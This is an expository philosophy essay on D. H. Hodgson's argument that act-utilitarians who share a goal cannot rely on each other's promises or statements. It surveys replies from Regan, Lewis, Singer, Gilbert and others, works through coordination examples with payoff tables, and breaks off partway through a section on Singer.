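# Whether act-utilitarians who know they share a goal can coordinate without promises

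## Act-utilitarians, shared goals and coordination problems

Act-utilitarianism holds that an act is right if and only if no other act open to the agent would have better total consequences for everyone, with the agent's own interests counting no more than anyone else's. Rule-utilitarians instead judge an act by the results of a rule under which everyone would act that way. An act-utilitarian keeps promises and tells the truth only when doing so has the best results, so people with other moral views may well hesitate to rely on one.

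D. H. Hodgson argued in 1967 that act-utilitarians dealing only with each other could not rely on each other's promises, or even on each other's statements, even though they all want the same thing, know that they do, and have no motive to cheat. Other philosophers thought he must have made a mistake, but they disagreed about where it lay.

### Actual results and expected results

The definition leaves open whether an act's actual results matter or the results that the agent had reason to expect. In *Utilitarianism for and against* (Smart and Williams 1973), J. J. C. Smart defended the theory and used a separate word for each case. He called an act "right" if it in fact produces the best results, and "rational" if it is likely to do so on the evidence available to the agent. A man who pulled a drowning stranger out of a river near Berchtesgaden in 1938, and then found that he had rescued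 Hitler, did the wrong thing in Smart's sense, although he had no evidence that counted against the rescue.

The objective version of act-utilitarianism judges an act by its actual results. The expected-value version judges it by the sum of the values of its possible results, each multiplied by its probability on the agent's evidence. The act with the highest expected value may not be the one most likely to turn out best, as a case from Regan's *Utilitarianism and Co-operation* (1980) shows. A hundred people can join a project. If at least sixty join, it yields a benefit of 110 units, and further helpers add nothing. Anyone who stays out can produce 1 unit alone. Suppose one of them thinks every number of other participants, from 0 to 99, is equally likely. Her joining matters only if exactly 59 others join, which has a probability of one in a hundred, so staying out will almost certainly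 turn out better. But joining has an expected value of 110/100, or 1.1 units, against a certain 1 unit for staying out, so on the expected-value version she ought to join.

In both versions, an act's consequences are the difference it makes, given what everyone else does. If eighty people are already working on the project, the eighty-first adds nothing and should go and produce her 1 unit. (Peter Singer proposed crediting each participant with an equal share of the benefit instead. Regan objected that the hundredth helper would then join for a 1.1-unit share of the credit, even though this would lose a real unit of good.) If the agent cannot influence what other people do, she treats it as a given. This is harmless unless the others are also act-utilitarians, who treat her choice in the same way.

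### Why it is not a prisoners' dilemma

Game theorists call any situation in which the outcome depends on several people's choices a "game". In a common-interest game, every participant ranks the outcomes in the same way. Two act-utilitarians are in such a game almost automatically, because each ranks outcomes by their total value.

Act-utilitarians do have to agree on what is valuable. Smart describes two parents who are equally benevolent and agree on all the facts. One would rather have one very happy son at Eton and three at the grammar school. The other would rather have all four moderately happy at a middling school. Smart thought such disagreements arise only within narrow limits. Regan takes no view on what is good, and assumes only that each combination of acts leads to a state of the world with a definite value. On that assumption, two act-utilitarians who know the facts have nothing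 left to disagree about.

Sharing a goal rules out the prisoners' dilemma, the best-known way for co-operation to fail. In it, each person does better for herself by defecting, whatever the other does, but both are worse off if both defect than if both co-operate. Suppose each gets 3 if both co-operate and 1 if neither does, while a lone defector gets 4 and her partner 0. A self-interested player defects, since 4 beats 3 and 1 beats 0. An act-utilitarian compares the totals, which are 6 if both co-operate, 4 if one does and 2 if neither does, so she co-operates whatever the other person does.

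Regan proves that a group of any size with a single common goal cannot face a prisoners' dilemma, so temptation to defect is not the source of any trouble act-utilitarians have with each other. Suppose such a group did face one. Each person would have an act that is best for the goal whatever the others do, yet some other pattern of behaviour would produce a higher total than everyone choosing that act. If people switched from this other pattern to their best acts one at a time, no switch could lower the total. Once everyone had switched, the total would be at least as high as at the start, which contradicts the supposition.

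### Whiff and Poof

Regan's own example of the problem involves two agents, Whiff and Poof, and he credits Allan Gibbard with an essentially identical case from 1965. Each agent has a button and can push it or not, and neither can influence the other's choice. Each outcome needs only one number because that number is the value of the whole resulting state of the world.

| | Poof pushes | Poof does not push |
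|---|---|---|
| **Whiff pushes** | 10 | 0 |
| **Whiff does not push** | 0 | 6 |

The best pattern, the combination of everyone's acts that has the best total consequences, is for both to push. It is also an equilibrium, meaning that nobody could do better by changing only their own act. If Poof pushes, Whiff gets 10 by pushing and 0 by not pushing, and the same holds for Poof if Whiff pushes.

The outcome in which neither pushes is also an equilibrium. If Poof does not push, Whiff would reduce the total from 6 to 0 by pushing, so he is right not to push, and the same holds for Poof. Each does the best he can given what the other does, yet together they lose 4 units. The two outcomes in which only one pushes are not equilibria, since either agent could improve on 0 by switching. Regan used this example to argue that a shared goal is not enough for coordination.

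The objective version therefore gives Whiff no instruction until Poof's behaviour is settled. The expected-value version does give him one, provided that he has some idea of what Poof will do. Let *p* be the probability, on Whiff's evidence, that Poof pushes. Pushing is worth 10*p*, since it yields 10 if Poof pushes and nothing otherwise. Not pushing is worth 6(1 − *p*). Whiff should push if

10*p* > 6(1 − *p*), that is, if 16*p* > 6, or *p* > 3/8.

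Whiff doesn't need to be very confident that Poof will push for pushing to be the better choice. If he has no idea what Poof will do and treats the two possibilities as equally likely, pushing has an expected value of 5 and not pushing 3. If he thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that Poof will push, the values are 3 and 4.2, and he should not push.

Whiff has difficulty assigning a value to *p* because Poof is making the same calculation about him. Each will push if he thinks it more than 3/8 likely that the other will. Smart met the same problem in a case about fuel rationing. A lone act-utilitarian in wartime England, asked to keep his home cool, can predict that his conventional neighbours will comply, and then work out whether his own extra heating does any harm. In a society made up entirely of act-utilitarians, each person needs to know what the others will do before he can plan,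 which Smart called a circularity.

### Two equally good patterns

In Whiff and Poof one equilibrium is plainly better than the other, but in other cases the equilibria are equally good, so agents can't choose between them by comparing their value. Drivers do equally well if everyone keeps left or if everyone keeps right, and badly if some do one and some the other. Two people about to collide on a pavement are in the same position. If matching is worth the same on either side, the threshold is exactly one half, and a driver who thinks others are equally likely to keep left or right has no reason to prefer either.

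Sometimes the equally good patterns require people in identical positions to act differently. Regan imagines Charlotte and Emily beside a plot of grass worth 10 units untouched. One crossing does 3 units of damage and saves the walker 4 units of trouble, for a total of 11. Two crossings destroy the grass, for a total of 8. The best result is for exactly one of them to cross, but the values don't determine which one. Each should cross only if she thinks the chance that the other will cross is below 1/4. If both think so, both cross, and they get the worst result.

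### What they know about each other

So far the agents have known little besides the payoffs. Hodgson's challenge concerns people who know much more, because they have common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of students who have each learned privately that their instructor will be late. Each may think that she is the only one who knows. When one student says it aloud, everyone learns that the others know too, and the fact becomes common knowledge.

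Further levels of knowledge about one another can matter a good deal. Regan discusses a society of a thousand people under a dictator, where a spontaneous uprising of five hundred would succeed and anything smaller would get the rebels killed. If all thousand are convinced act-utilitarians but each believes the others are selfish, nobody rises, and nobody acts wrongly, since one rebel alone would die for nothing. Even if they all learn each other's motives, each might still wrongly believe that a successful uprising would do more harm than good. Regan finds that removing every such obstacle requires assuming that they know each other's motives, know that they all understand the consequences, know that everyone knows these things, "and so on without limit".

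The debate usually grants that act-utilitarians such as Whiff and Poof have common knowledge of the payoffs and of their shared goal. That may not give them common knowledge of what they will *do*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a couple who lose each other in a department store with four floors and would be equally happy to meet on any of them. The husband should go to the second floor only if he is confident enough that his wife will go there. She will go only if she is confident enough that he will, so he needs to be confident about her confidence in him, and so on. This regress would end if they had common knowledge that both were heading for the second floor, but they have common knowledge only that both want to meet.

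### Possible, guaranteed, and for what reason

Coordination is possible if two people can both act as act-utilitarianism requires and end up with 10. It is guaranteed if two people who both act as the theory requires, given as much common knowledge as we like, must end up with 10. Regan thought that critics and defenders of the theory had talked past each other because they missed this distinction. Critics showed that act-utilitarians might fail to coordinate and concluded that they sometimes must, while defenders showed that they could succeed and concluded that they would.

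If they do push, the shared goal might supply the reason by itself, once it is common knowledge, or the reason might come from somewhere else, such as habit, past experience or a quirk of human psychology. Smart's answer to his circularity relies on a reason of the second kind. Borrowing from Thomas Schelling's work on coordination, he pointed out that two parachutists who land apart in enemy country and need to find each other will both make for a bridge if it is the only feature that stands out on the map. An act-utilitarian, he said, should take this propensity as an empirical fact about human beings and plan accordingly. Two agents with the same goal but without the propensity would have no such fact to plan on.

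A promise would ordinarily let such people coordinate. Whiff only has to raise Poof's estimate of the chance that Whiff will push above 3/8, and "I promise to push" would ordinarily raise it well above that. If two people had to choose between the left and right sides of the pavement, a word from either would be enough. But promises ordinarily carry weight partly because people feel bound to keep them, and an act-utilitarian does not feel bound in that way. Smart, for example, says that if he had promised a dying man on a desert island to give the man's hoard of gold to the South Australian Jockey Club, he would give it instead to a hospital that needed an X-ray machine, so long as nobody else knew of the promise.

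So if Whiff's promise is to get Poof to push, Poof must expect Whiff to keep it because keeping it will have the best results. Keeping it will have the best results only if Poof pushes too, and Poof will push only if he expects Whiff to keep it.

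## Hodgson's argument that act-utilitarians cannot rely on each other's word

D. H. Hodgson, an Australian who later became a judge, set out this circle in *Consequences of Utilitarianism* (1967). He concluded that people acting on the act-utilitarian principle would probably produce worse results than people following more specific moral rules, such as a rule about keeping promises. He thought the harm would come "quite independently of the misapplication of that principle" (quoted in MIT OpenCourseWare's *24.231 Ethics Handout 15*), so his objection differed from the familiar one that people would miscalculate or favour themselves.

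He therefore imagined a society that applies the principle perfectly. Everyone accepts act-utilitarianism, everyone correctly works out what it requires, and everyone knows that everyone else does both. The last assumption removes the usual ground for trust, although together the assumptions seem to make co-operation easier. Ordinarily, a woman relies on what a man tells her because she thinks he is honest, and an honest man tells the truth without first considering how she will respond. In Hodgson's society, she knows he tells the truth only when doing so will have the best results, and she has no other basis for predicting what he will say.

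### Telling the truth

Suppose a traveller comes to a fork and asks a stranger which road leads to the hospital. Both are act-utilitarians, and both want her to get there. He should name the right road if she will take his word, and the wrong one if she will do the opposite of what he says. Regan notes that Hodgson allows for the second case, since Hodgson's speaker might say something false in the hope that the hearer will disbelieve it. If she will ignore him, what he says makes no difference.

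She has the same kind of problem. She should take the road he names if he is going to name the right one, and the other road if he is going to name the wrong one. He will name the right road only if he expects her to believe him, so she has to know what he expects of her, and he has to know what she expects of him. She would reach the hospital if he told the truth and she believed him, or if he lied and she disbelieved him, just as drivers are safe if they all keep left or all keep right.

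Hodgson's argument may seem far-fetched to us because we live among people who have long used words in a regular way, so we know that people usually mean what they say. Hodgson asks whether act-utilitarians could have such a regularity at all. Adrian Piper defends this way of putting the question in *Classical Utilitarianism and the Free Rider*, a chapter of her book *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*. She argues that truth-telling and promising depend on shared expectations about how people use language, so we have to settle whether such general practices are possible before we ask about any single statement or promise. She doubts that people in Hodgson's act-utilitarian society could communicate at all.

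### Making a promise

The argument about promises has the same shape. Following the MIT OpenCourseWare handout, which divides it into eleven steps, we can put its core like this:

1. Promising is valuable because it lets people make firm plans, and it does this only while they expect each other to keep their promises.
2. A perfect act-utilitarian keeps a promise only when keeping it has the best consequences.
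3. Keeping it has the best consequences only if the other person expects him to keep it.
4. So he will reliably keep it only if he believes that she expects him to.
5. She knows this, so she will expect him to keep it only if she thinks he believes that she expects it.
6. Until she has some expectation, he has no reason to believe that she has one. She therefore has no reason to expect him to keep the promise, and he has no reason to keep it.

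The third step isn't true of every promise. If a man promises to take medicine to a sick neighbour, taking it may be best whether or not she expects him. But in that case he would have taken it anyway, so the promise made no difference to what he did. Hodgson needs the step only for promises meant to make a difference.

The last step matters most. If it holds, people who pursue the best results without making mistakes lose two practices that do a great deal of good.

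The circle predates Hodgson. Liberman (2020), in *Consequentialism and Promises*, cites a 1940 version by H. A. Prichard, who aimed it at the view that promises bind us because they raise expectations. On that view, a promise binds only if it raises an expectation, but it raises one only if the other person already thinks it binds. Hodgson's version is stronger, because he used the circle to argue that a practice of promising could never get started among utilitarians. Liberman thinks later criticism has seriously weakened Hodgson's argument.

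### The circle with numbers

An example, with numbers that are not Hodgson's, shows how the circle works. Ann promises to help Ben put up a barn on Saturday. Her help will be worth 10 if Ben relies on her, because he will have the timber and tools ready, and 0 if he doesn't, because nothing will be ready. She could instead spend the day at a soup kitchen, which is worth 2 either way.

| | Ben relies on Ann | Ben does not rely on Ann |
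|---|---|---|
| **Ann keeps her promise** | 10 | 0 |
| **Ann goes to the soup kitchen** | 2 | 2 |

If Ben relies on Ann and she knows it, she will come, and he will have been right to rely on her. If he doesn't rely on her and she knows it, she will go to the soup kitchen, and he will have been right not to. Both sets of expectations are internally consistent and fit everything the two know about each other, but the first produces 10 and the second produces 2.

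Ann should keep her promise if she thinks the chance that Ben is relying on her is greater than 1/5, since 10 × 1/5 = 2. To estimate that chance, she asks whether Ben thinks she will come. He thinks so if he believes that she thinks he is relying on her, which returns her to the question she started with. Whether she begins by supposing that he relies on her or that he doesn't, each further step confirms what she supposed. Hodgson claims that act-utilitarians cannot reason their way to the good outcome, however many steps they take.

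The example makes coordination too easy in one respect, because Ben loses nothing by relying on Ann. If he gets the timber ready and she doesn't come, the total is still 2, so he should rely on her if he thinks there is any chance at all that she will come. Ann could work this out and would come, so the circle would not arise.

Hodgson's argument has its full strength only if wasted preparation lowers the total. Suppose it lowers the total from 2 to 1. Ben should now rely on Ann only if he thinks the chance that she will come is greater than 1/11, and Ann should come only if she thinks the chance that he is relying on her is greater than 2/11. Each can now make things worse by being the only one to trust the other.

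These are low thresholds, and Peter Singer and J. L. Mackie based their replies on the idea that a promise only has to shift expectations a little. Hodgson has to claim that Ann and Ben have no grounds for even these small probabilities, and this is where his argument is most vulnerable. The sixth step establishes, at most, that Ben has no reason to expect Ann to come, not that he has a reason to expect she won't. Someone who treated the two possibilities as equally likely would get the timber ready. According to the handout, the argument leaves both people's expectations "underdetermined", a weaker conclusion than Hodgson's.

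### Why they could not form the habit

One remedy is to keep promises regularly until people come to rely on them, which breaks the circle. Liberman argues that the convention of ordinary promising gives people a reason to expect others to keep their word, and that utilitarians can approve of the convention because it makes everyone better off.

Hodgson accepted that act-utilitarians might have good reason to take such steps, but he denied that they could do so and still be act-utilitarians of the kind he had described. He wrote that the steps "would amount to a partial rejection" of act-utilitarianism. People would be forming a habit of doing acts they knew the principle did not justify, and they could form it only by resolving not to apply the principle to those acts.

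In the barn example, Ben doesn't rely on Ann for the first few Saturdays, so each time she turns up at the barn she produces 0 when she could have produced 2 at the soup kitchen. If she asks every Saturday which act would have the best results, she will go to the soup kitchen every time, so she has to stop asking to build the habit of going to the barn.

But perhaps turning up is the best act even at the beginning, because it helps to build a worthwhile practice. Suppose ten wasted Saturdays, which would lose 20 units, would persuade Ben to rely on her. Each Saturday after that would produce 10 units instead of 2, so the gains would make up the loss within three weeks. Ann would still be applying act-utilitarianism, but with a longer view of the consequences.

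There are two difficulties with this. The handout points out that a single kept promise usually does very little to support a general practice, so this reason may be easily outweighed. Hodgson's own difficulty is deeper. Ben knows that Ann turned up to make him expect her in future. This gives him a reason to expect her next Saturday only if she will have a reason to come then, which would again be to make him expect her on some later Saturday. Each visit is worth making only if a later one will be, so the explanation never ends.

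Piper thinks the same problem prevents the members of such a society from establishing a precedent, meaning an earlier success that they could all expect each other to repeat. She also considers a society that already had useful habits before everyone converted to act-utilitarianism and that carries on with them, but she doesn't think this removes the difficulty. Ann could ask whether following an inherited habit today would have the best results. Still, an inherited habit is much easier to keep up than a new one is to start. If Ben already relies on Ann, keeping her promise is worth 10 against 2, so she would keep it whether she followed the habit or the principle. The two conflict only when some other act would be worth more than 10.

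### Punishing criminals

Hodgson used similar reasoning to argue that act-utilitarians could not deter crime by threatening to punish it. Threats are a harder case for them than promises, since criminals don't share their goal. Regan thinks threats are also the more important case, because if act-utilitarians could make their threats credible, nobody would doubt that they could make their promises credible to each other.

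Regan replaces the legal system with a single ruler, Rex, whom everyone knows to be an act-utilitarian, and assumes that punishment does good only by deterring later crimes. Suppose there will be exactly ten opportunities for crime. Punishing the tenth crime would cause suffering and deter nobody, so Rex won't punish it. Punishing the ninth could do good only by making people expect punishment for the tenth, and they know that Rex won't punish the tenth. So he won't punish the ninth either. The same reasoning applies to each earlier crime, back to the first, so criminals can do as they please.

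If the opportunities for crime never end, there is no last crime to reason back from, so Hodgson's argument takes a different form. Suppose act-utilitarianism requires Rex to punish every crime. Everyone then already knows that he will punish the second crime and all later ones. Punishing the first doesn't change what they expect, so act-utilitarianism doesn't require it, which contradicts the supposition.

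Regan replies that both arguments rest on an unstated assumption that nothing Rex does can change what people expect of him. If this were true, punishment would be useless, and act-utilitarianism would be right to forbid it. But Hodgson is entitled to assume only that people *know* that Rex is an act-utilitarian, and someone who knows a thing is normally still open to evidence against it. If Rex let the first few crimes go, people would come to expect him to let others go, so he has a reason to punish the first ones. He doesn't need to hide his views either. Regan drafts a proclamation in which Rex explains that he is an act-utilitarian, that his subjects' expectations depend on what he does, and that the theory will therefore require him to punish crimes.

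I think this is a good answer to the argument as Hodgson gave it, although Regan's positive case is thin. People can influence what others expect of them by how they behave, and Regan asks why act-utilitarians should be any different. He admits that a very firm belief that Rex will not punish would cause more trouble if the number of possible crimes were finite, but he leaves that case aside because real criminals can never tell which crime will be the last. He also thinks that a Rex who never punished anyone would probably satisfy act-utilitarianism too, since one isolated punishment would change few people's expectations. He reaches the same verdict on promising and truth-telling, agreeing with Hodgson that universal obedience to act-utilitarianism does not guarantee these practices but denying that it makes them impossible.

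Ann can use the same answer. If she turns up on enough Saturdays, Ben will probably begin to expect her, whatever he thinks of her reasons, because people tend to repeat themselves. But like Smart's parachutists, she would then be relying on a fact about human beings as well as on the shared goal.

### One act-utilitarian among ordinary people

Hodgson made a separate claim about an act-utilitarian whose neighbours all hold other moral views. Sumner (1969), in a review of Hodgson's book also titled *Consequences of Utilitarianism*, calls this person Smith and lists the conditions. Smith accepts act-utilitarianism and applies it correctly. Nobody else accepts it, but everyone knows that Smith does and understands what follows from this. The neighbours do not criticise him for acting on his principle, and Smith knows all of this about them. Hodgson claims that Smith's acceptance of the principle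 will still prevent some good results that would otherwise have been possible.

If Smith's neighbours were not assumed to be tolerant, he might do badly only because they shunned him. Since they are tolerant, the loss has to come from their ability to predict him. Smart's desert-island promise is an example, since it would have given the dying man no comfort if he had known that his companion was an act-utilitarian. Smith still does the best he can on every occasion, but he has lost some of the better options because his neighbours know his views.

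The neighbours' distrust isn't circular in this case, because they have good reason to think, correctly, that Smith will break a promise whenever breaking it does slightly more good. They also don't share his goal, which is why Regan thinks winning the trust of such people is harder than co-ordination among act-utilitarians. If Smith keeps his promises where people can see him, they may come to trust him, and this gives him a utilitarian reason to keep those promises. That reason doesn't apply to promises that nobody else will ever hear about.

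### Would the argument make act-utilitarianism false?

Even if Hodgson was right about all of this, it would not obviously follow that act-utilitarianism is false. According to the handout, if the theory is true, people shouldn't believe it, or at least shouldn't always live by it. But whether a belief is true is a separate question from whether it does people good. There might be fewer accidents if every driver believed that the roads were icy, even when they were dry.

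An act-utilitarian can even endorse this result without contradiction. Teaching people the theory and training oneself to stop consulting it are both acts, so an act-utilitarian judges them by their consequences. The handout compares promise-keeping with parents' love for their children. A loving parent will sometimes give her own child a benefit when she could have given a stranger a much greater one. On the act-utilitarian view this is wrong, yet people who did not love their children would do far more harm. An act-utilitarian can therefore recommend that parents love their children while condemning some of what they do out of love. Utilitarianism does not refute itself by implying that people should neglect it, although Liberman describes Hodgson as arguing that it is self-refuting.

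However, the comparison doesn't fully answer Hodgson's objection. According to the theory, the loving parent acts wrongly, whereas everyone in Hodgson's society acts rightly and the results are still bad. Regan distinguishes between accepting a theory and satisfying it, which means doing what it requires, and he thinks the results of satisfying it matter more when we choose between theories. If the results are bad when everyone satisfies a theory, the theory itself may be flawed.

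Derek Parfit later called a theory self-defeating if people who successfully followed it would do worse by its own standards than if they had not followed it. Sachs (2004) explains that Parfit thought this objection applied to almost any theory that gives different people different aims, as ordinary morality does when it tells each of us to look after our own children. He did not think it applied to act-consequentialism, the family of theories that includes act-utilitarianism, which gives everyone the same aim.

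I don't think Hodgson's argument is a counterexample to this. Ann and Ben both do what act-utilitarianism requires if she goes to the soup kitchen and he doesn't rely on her, which gives a total of 2, and also if she comes and he relies on her, which gives a total of 10. Regan proves that whenever a group achieves the best possible results, every member has satisfied act-utilitarianism, so the theory never forbids the better outcome. If Hodgson's argument is sound, it shows that Ann and Ben can't work out from the theory alone which of the two outcomes to aim for.

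How serious Hodgson's argument is for act-utilitarianism depends on what we think a moral theory is for. If a theory only has to say which acts are right, the argument does not refute act-utilitarianism. But some philosophers think that a whole society must also be able to accept the theory openly and live by it. Piper calls this the publicity condition, and she concludes that the idea of an ideal act-utilitarian society that meets it is incoherent. For anyone who accepts the condition, Hodgson's argument would count against the truth of act-utilitarianism. An act-utilitarian can reply that publicising a principle is itself an act, to be judged by its consequences.

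## Replies to Hodgson from Lewis, Singer and Mackie

In *Utilitarianism and Truthfulness* (1972), David Lewis replied to Hodgson that act-utilitarians who know they share a goal may reason from anything they know, including facts that have nothing to do with act-utilitarianism. Peter Singer, in *Is Act-Utilitarianism Self-Defeating?* (1972), and J. L. Mackie, in *The Disutility of Act-Utilitarianism* (1973), argued that even a slight shift in expectations will grow into a large one when people share a goal and reason about each other.

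### Lewis's two buttons

Lewis imagined two rational act-utilitarians in separate rooms, each with a red button and a green one. As Piper (1978) recounts the case in *Utility, Publicity and Manipulation*, the results are best only if both press the same colour. One tells the other that he has pressed red. By Hodgson's circular reasoning, the other has no reason to believe him.

In the abstract that PhilArchive reproduces, Lewis replies that Hodgson tacitly gives his utilitarians no premises except the ones he lays down in describing them. Hodgson describes them as rational act-utilitarians who know this about each other. It doesn't follow that they know nothing else. Lewis adds one more premise, which Piper reports: both will be truthful whenever it is best to give the other true beliefs about something they know. The woman can then reason as follows:

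1. He knows which button he pressed.
2. It is best for her to have a true belief about this, because she can then press the same one.
3. So he is telling the truth.
4. He told her that he pressed red, so she should press red.

He can see that she will reason this way. If he pressed red and tells her so, they will match, and if he tells her that he pressed green, they won't. Act-utilitarianism therefore requires him to tell the truth. Hodgson had objected that people who trained themselves to keep promises would be setting the principle aside, but this objection doesn't apply to Lewis's pair, because neither of them ever prefers honesty to good results.

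The opposite premise, that people in their position always name the wrong colour, would work just as well if both knew it. He would press red and report green, and she would press red. Act-utilitarianism permits both arrangements and doesn't favour either, so the pair need some further fact about themselves to know which one they are in. Lewis's reply shows that they can coordinate while remaining act-utilitarians, but it relies on something beyond their shared goal.

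### Precedent and salience

Lewis had already explained how people might come by such a fact in *Convention* (1969), a book about regularities that people follow because they expect others to, when a different regularity would have worked too. In one of his examples, the telephone service in Oberlin, Ohio, used to cut off local calls after three minutes without warning. To resume the call, one person had to ring back while the other waited. It would have worked equally well for either person to ring, but in Oberlin the original caller did it.

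The economist Robert Sugden, in *How inductive inferences can be grounded on salience alone*, sets out how a resident would reason when a call breaks off. In the past, she rang back if she had made the call and waited if she had received it, and this always worked. Other residents have probably had the same experience and noticed the same pattern. So when a friend's call to her breaks off, she expects the friend to ring back, and she waits. She finds further support for waiting when she considers how things look to the friend, and again when she considers how the friend thinks they look to her.

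Ann's reasoning about Ben would also have confirmed any expectation she started with, but she had none. The Oberlin resident starts with a memory of what people did last time, so the same reasoning leads her to an answer.

Lewis regarded precedent as one kind of salience, the quality that makes an option stand out so that people expect each other to choose it. A past success can make an option stand out in this way. Lewis took the idea of salience from Thomas Schelling. In one of Schelling's games, two people who cannot communicate each write down "heads" or "tails" and succeed if they write the same word. The payoffs are the same for both words, yet large majorities choose "heads". Lewis suggested that people might pick the salient option as a last resort, or expect others to pick it, or expect others to expect this, and that some mixture of these would be enough for them to coordinate.

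Precedent helps only if people agree about what counts as doing the same thing again. The rule "the caller rings back until tonight, and waits from tomorrow" fits every past call in Oberlin as well as the ordinary rule that the caller rings back. Lewis answered that people find the same analogies natural and ignore the rest. Sugden points out that Lewis treats this, and the tendency to repeat what has worked, as facts about human beings. Lewis does not try to prove that a rational agent must share these tendencies.

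### Could act-utilitarians start a convention?

Lewis explains how a convention keeps going once people have it. He did not try to explain why conventions exist in the first place, and Piper thinks this leaves Hodgson's question unanswered. She makes the same complaint about a similar reply in Allan Gibbard's 1971 Harvard dissertation. In Gibbard's example, two act-utilitarians have agreed to play tennis, and each will go to the courts only if he thinks it likely enough that the other will. Gibbard supposes that they have common knowledge of whether people in their society have kept such agreements before.

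Piper says that Lewis and Gibbard assume their utilitarians already have a regularity and then show that they can use it, whereas Hodgson denied that they could ever have acquired one. In her later chapter *Classical Utilitarianism and the Free Rider*, she demands a proof that truth-telling and promise-keeping could arise from utilitarian reasoning alone, without relying on expectations people already had.

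She also thinks that examples with only two options, such as two buttons or a choice between the courts and home, make the problem look too easy. If an agreement carries no weight, the other player might go to the courts, stay at home, walk the dog, break a window or do a headstand. The number of options could change what a player should do. Suppose a game is worth 10, a wasted trip to the courts is worth 0, and anything else either player does with the afternoon is worth 1. A player should go to the courts if he thinks the chance that the other will come is greater than 1/10. If the other has two options that seem equally likely, the chance is 1/2 and he should go, but with twenty it is 1/20 and he should stay away.

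But an act-utilitarian has no reason to treat all twenty as equally likely. If walking the dog does more good than breaking a window, whatever the other player does, a partner who wants the best results won't break a window. Each player can rule out every act that is worse than some other act in all circumstances. That leaves a choice between going to the courts and doing the best alternative, which is close to the problem Lewis and Gibbard described.

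Piper's demand for a proof from utilitarian reasoning alone is harder to meet, but Lewis doesn't need such a proof. Hodgson claimed that people who fit his description cannot rely on each other's word. To refute him, Lewis only has to describe people who fit it and can rely on each other's word. They may know things that the description doesn't imply, as long as that knowledge doesn't contradict it.

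A convention can also begin without anyone having a reason to begin it, since, as Piper herself reports, Lewis holds that a precedent may arise by chance. Suppose the two people in the button rooms don't know what to expect of each other and press at random. Neither acts wrongly, because act-utilitarianism allows either choice when both buttons have the same expected value. They will match about half the time, so the chance that they have matched at least once after five rounds, and therefore have a precedent, is 31 in 32.

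This works less well for the tennis players. Random trials cause the people in the button rooms no avoidable loss, but a player who goes to the courts without thinking his partner likely enough to come gives up something better. An act-utilitarian would do that only if he expected the lesson to be worth the loss. Gibbard thought it sometimes would be, and he called this a "teaching effect". Piper answers with Hodgson's argument that keeping one agreement gives nobody a reason to expect that another will be kept. Ann met the same difficulty when she tried to build a habit of turning up at the barn. In both cases, the lesson works only if people tend to expect others to repeat what they have done.

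### Does salience give a reason?

Gilbert (1989), in *Rationality and Salience*, asks why purely rational people in the button rooms should press red again just because they remember matching on red last time.

In Gilbert's example, a kidnapper holds Sally and Joe in separate cells and gives each a board with red, blue, yellow and purple buttons. He will free them if they press the same colour and kill them otherwise. Before they choose, both hear a radio report about the President's birthday party, where the tablecloths, the waiters' jackets and the First Lady's outfit were red and the dessert was strawberry. Red now stands out, and both know that it stands out for both of them. Gilbert assumes that they also have common knowledge that both are rational and want to live, and that they know nothing else relevant to the choice.

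Sally should press red if Joe will. But when she tries to work out whether he will, she finds that he is trying to work out the same thing about her, so following his reasoning doesn't tell her what to do. Gilbert adds that using probabilities doesn't help, since Sally still needs a reason to think red more likely than blue. That everyone has noticed red is not by itself a reason to expect anyone to press it. If the radio had reported that Sally and Joe both have a phobia of red and will avoid it no matter what, red would have stood out even more, but it would have been a terrible choice.

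The philosopher David Gauthier had proposed a way out: Sally can redescribe her four options as two, pressing the colour that stands out or pressing one at random. She and her partner are sure to match if both press the one that stands out, but the chance of matching is 1/4 if either presses at random.

| | Joe presses the salient colour | Joe presses at random |
|---|---|---|
| **Sally presses the salient colour** | 1 | 1/4 |
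| **Sally presses at random** | 1/4 | 1/4 |

On this description, Sally can never do worse by pressing red, and she does better if Joe presses it too. Gilbert replies that this helps only if Joe has simplified his choice in the same way. The table leaves out the possibility that he is leaning towards blue, in which case Sally loses by pressing red. She needs a reason to think that Joe will use the table, just as she needed a reason to think that he would press red.

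Gilbert's argument seems correct for the agents she describes, and she thinks Lewis probably agreed with its conclusion. She does not deny that human beings coordinate by choosing the option that stands out. On her explanation, each of us simply feels drawn to it, and if we know that others do too, we have every reason to follow the feeling, since they will probably follow theirs. So Sally should treat the fact that Joe is human as evidence about what he will press.

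Schelling thought a rational agent may depend on a quirk of psychology. Sugden explains that Schelling wanted principles of play that work for real players with real partners. A player should follow such a principle if it serves her interests given what her partner is likely to do, and if it would still serve them when her partner followed it too. Pressing red meets both conditions. If Sally followed a theory that required her to disregard the radio report, she would be less likely to survive than people who had never studied the problem.

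Gilbert's objection and Schelling's advice are therefore compatible. Sally can have a good reason to press red, but that reason depends partly on what she knows about people. Gilbert notes that we might one day meet rational beings without human psychologies, and Sally would not have this reason to expect one of them to press red.

### Singer's bus

According to Piper, Singer thought Hodgson had shown only that act-utilitarians lack a sufficient reason to tell the truth and keep their promises, not that they have a reason to lie or break them. Even a small reason to tell the truth would therefore be enough, and Singer offered several.

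Singer used a case about a bus to illustrate that a question usually has one true answer and many false ones. Suppose, with numbers that are not Singer's, that a visitor asks which of ten buses goes to the hospital. She is equally likely to believe or disbelieve the answer, and if she disbelieves it, she will pick one of the other nine buses at random. If the speaker names the right bus, she has a 1/2 chance of catching it. If he names a wrong one, she will catch the right one only if she disbelieves him and then happens to pick it, which has a chance of 1/2 × 1/9, or 1/18. Telling the truth is nine times as likely to get her to the hospital, so he will tell the truth. She can work this out, so she will believe him.

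The MIT OpenCourseWare handout objects that this depends on the choice of question. If someone asks whether there is a late train on Monday evenings, there are only two answers, and disbelieving the false one is as useful as believing the true one. Singer thought that any question could be rephrased to have more than two answers. The handout gives the example of also asking whether the moon is made of cheese, which adds false answers but doesn't affect what the traveller would do about the train.

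Another difficulty is that Singer's starting probability of one half already assumes that the speaker knows something and is trying to convey it, directly or in reverse. If the visitor thought his answer was random, she would give it a 1/10 probability of being right, since there are ten buses, and would have no more reason to catch the bus he named than any other. But any probability above 1/10 would be enough for her to catch it, so Singer can start well below one half, as long as the visitor doesn't think the answer is pure noise.

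### How a slight tilt grows

Besides questions with many answers, Singer considered someone who volunteers the remark that a film is worth seeing. He argued that it is a little easier to take such a remark as true than as false, so the hearer is, as Regan quotes him, "just a fraction more likely to take it at face value", and the speaker knows this.

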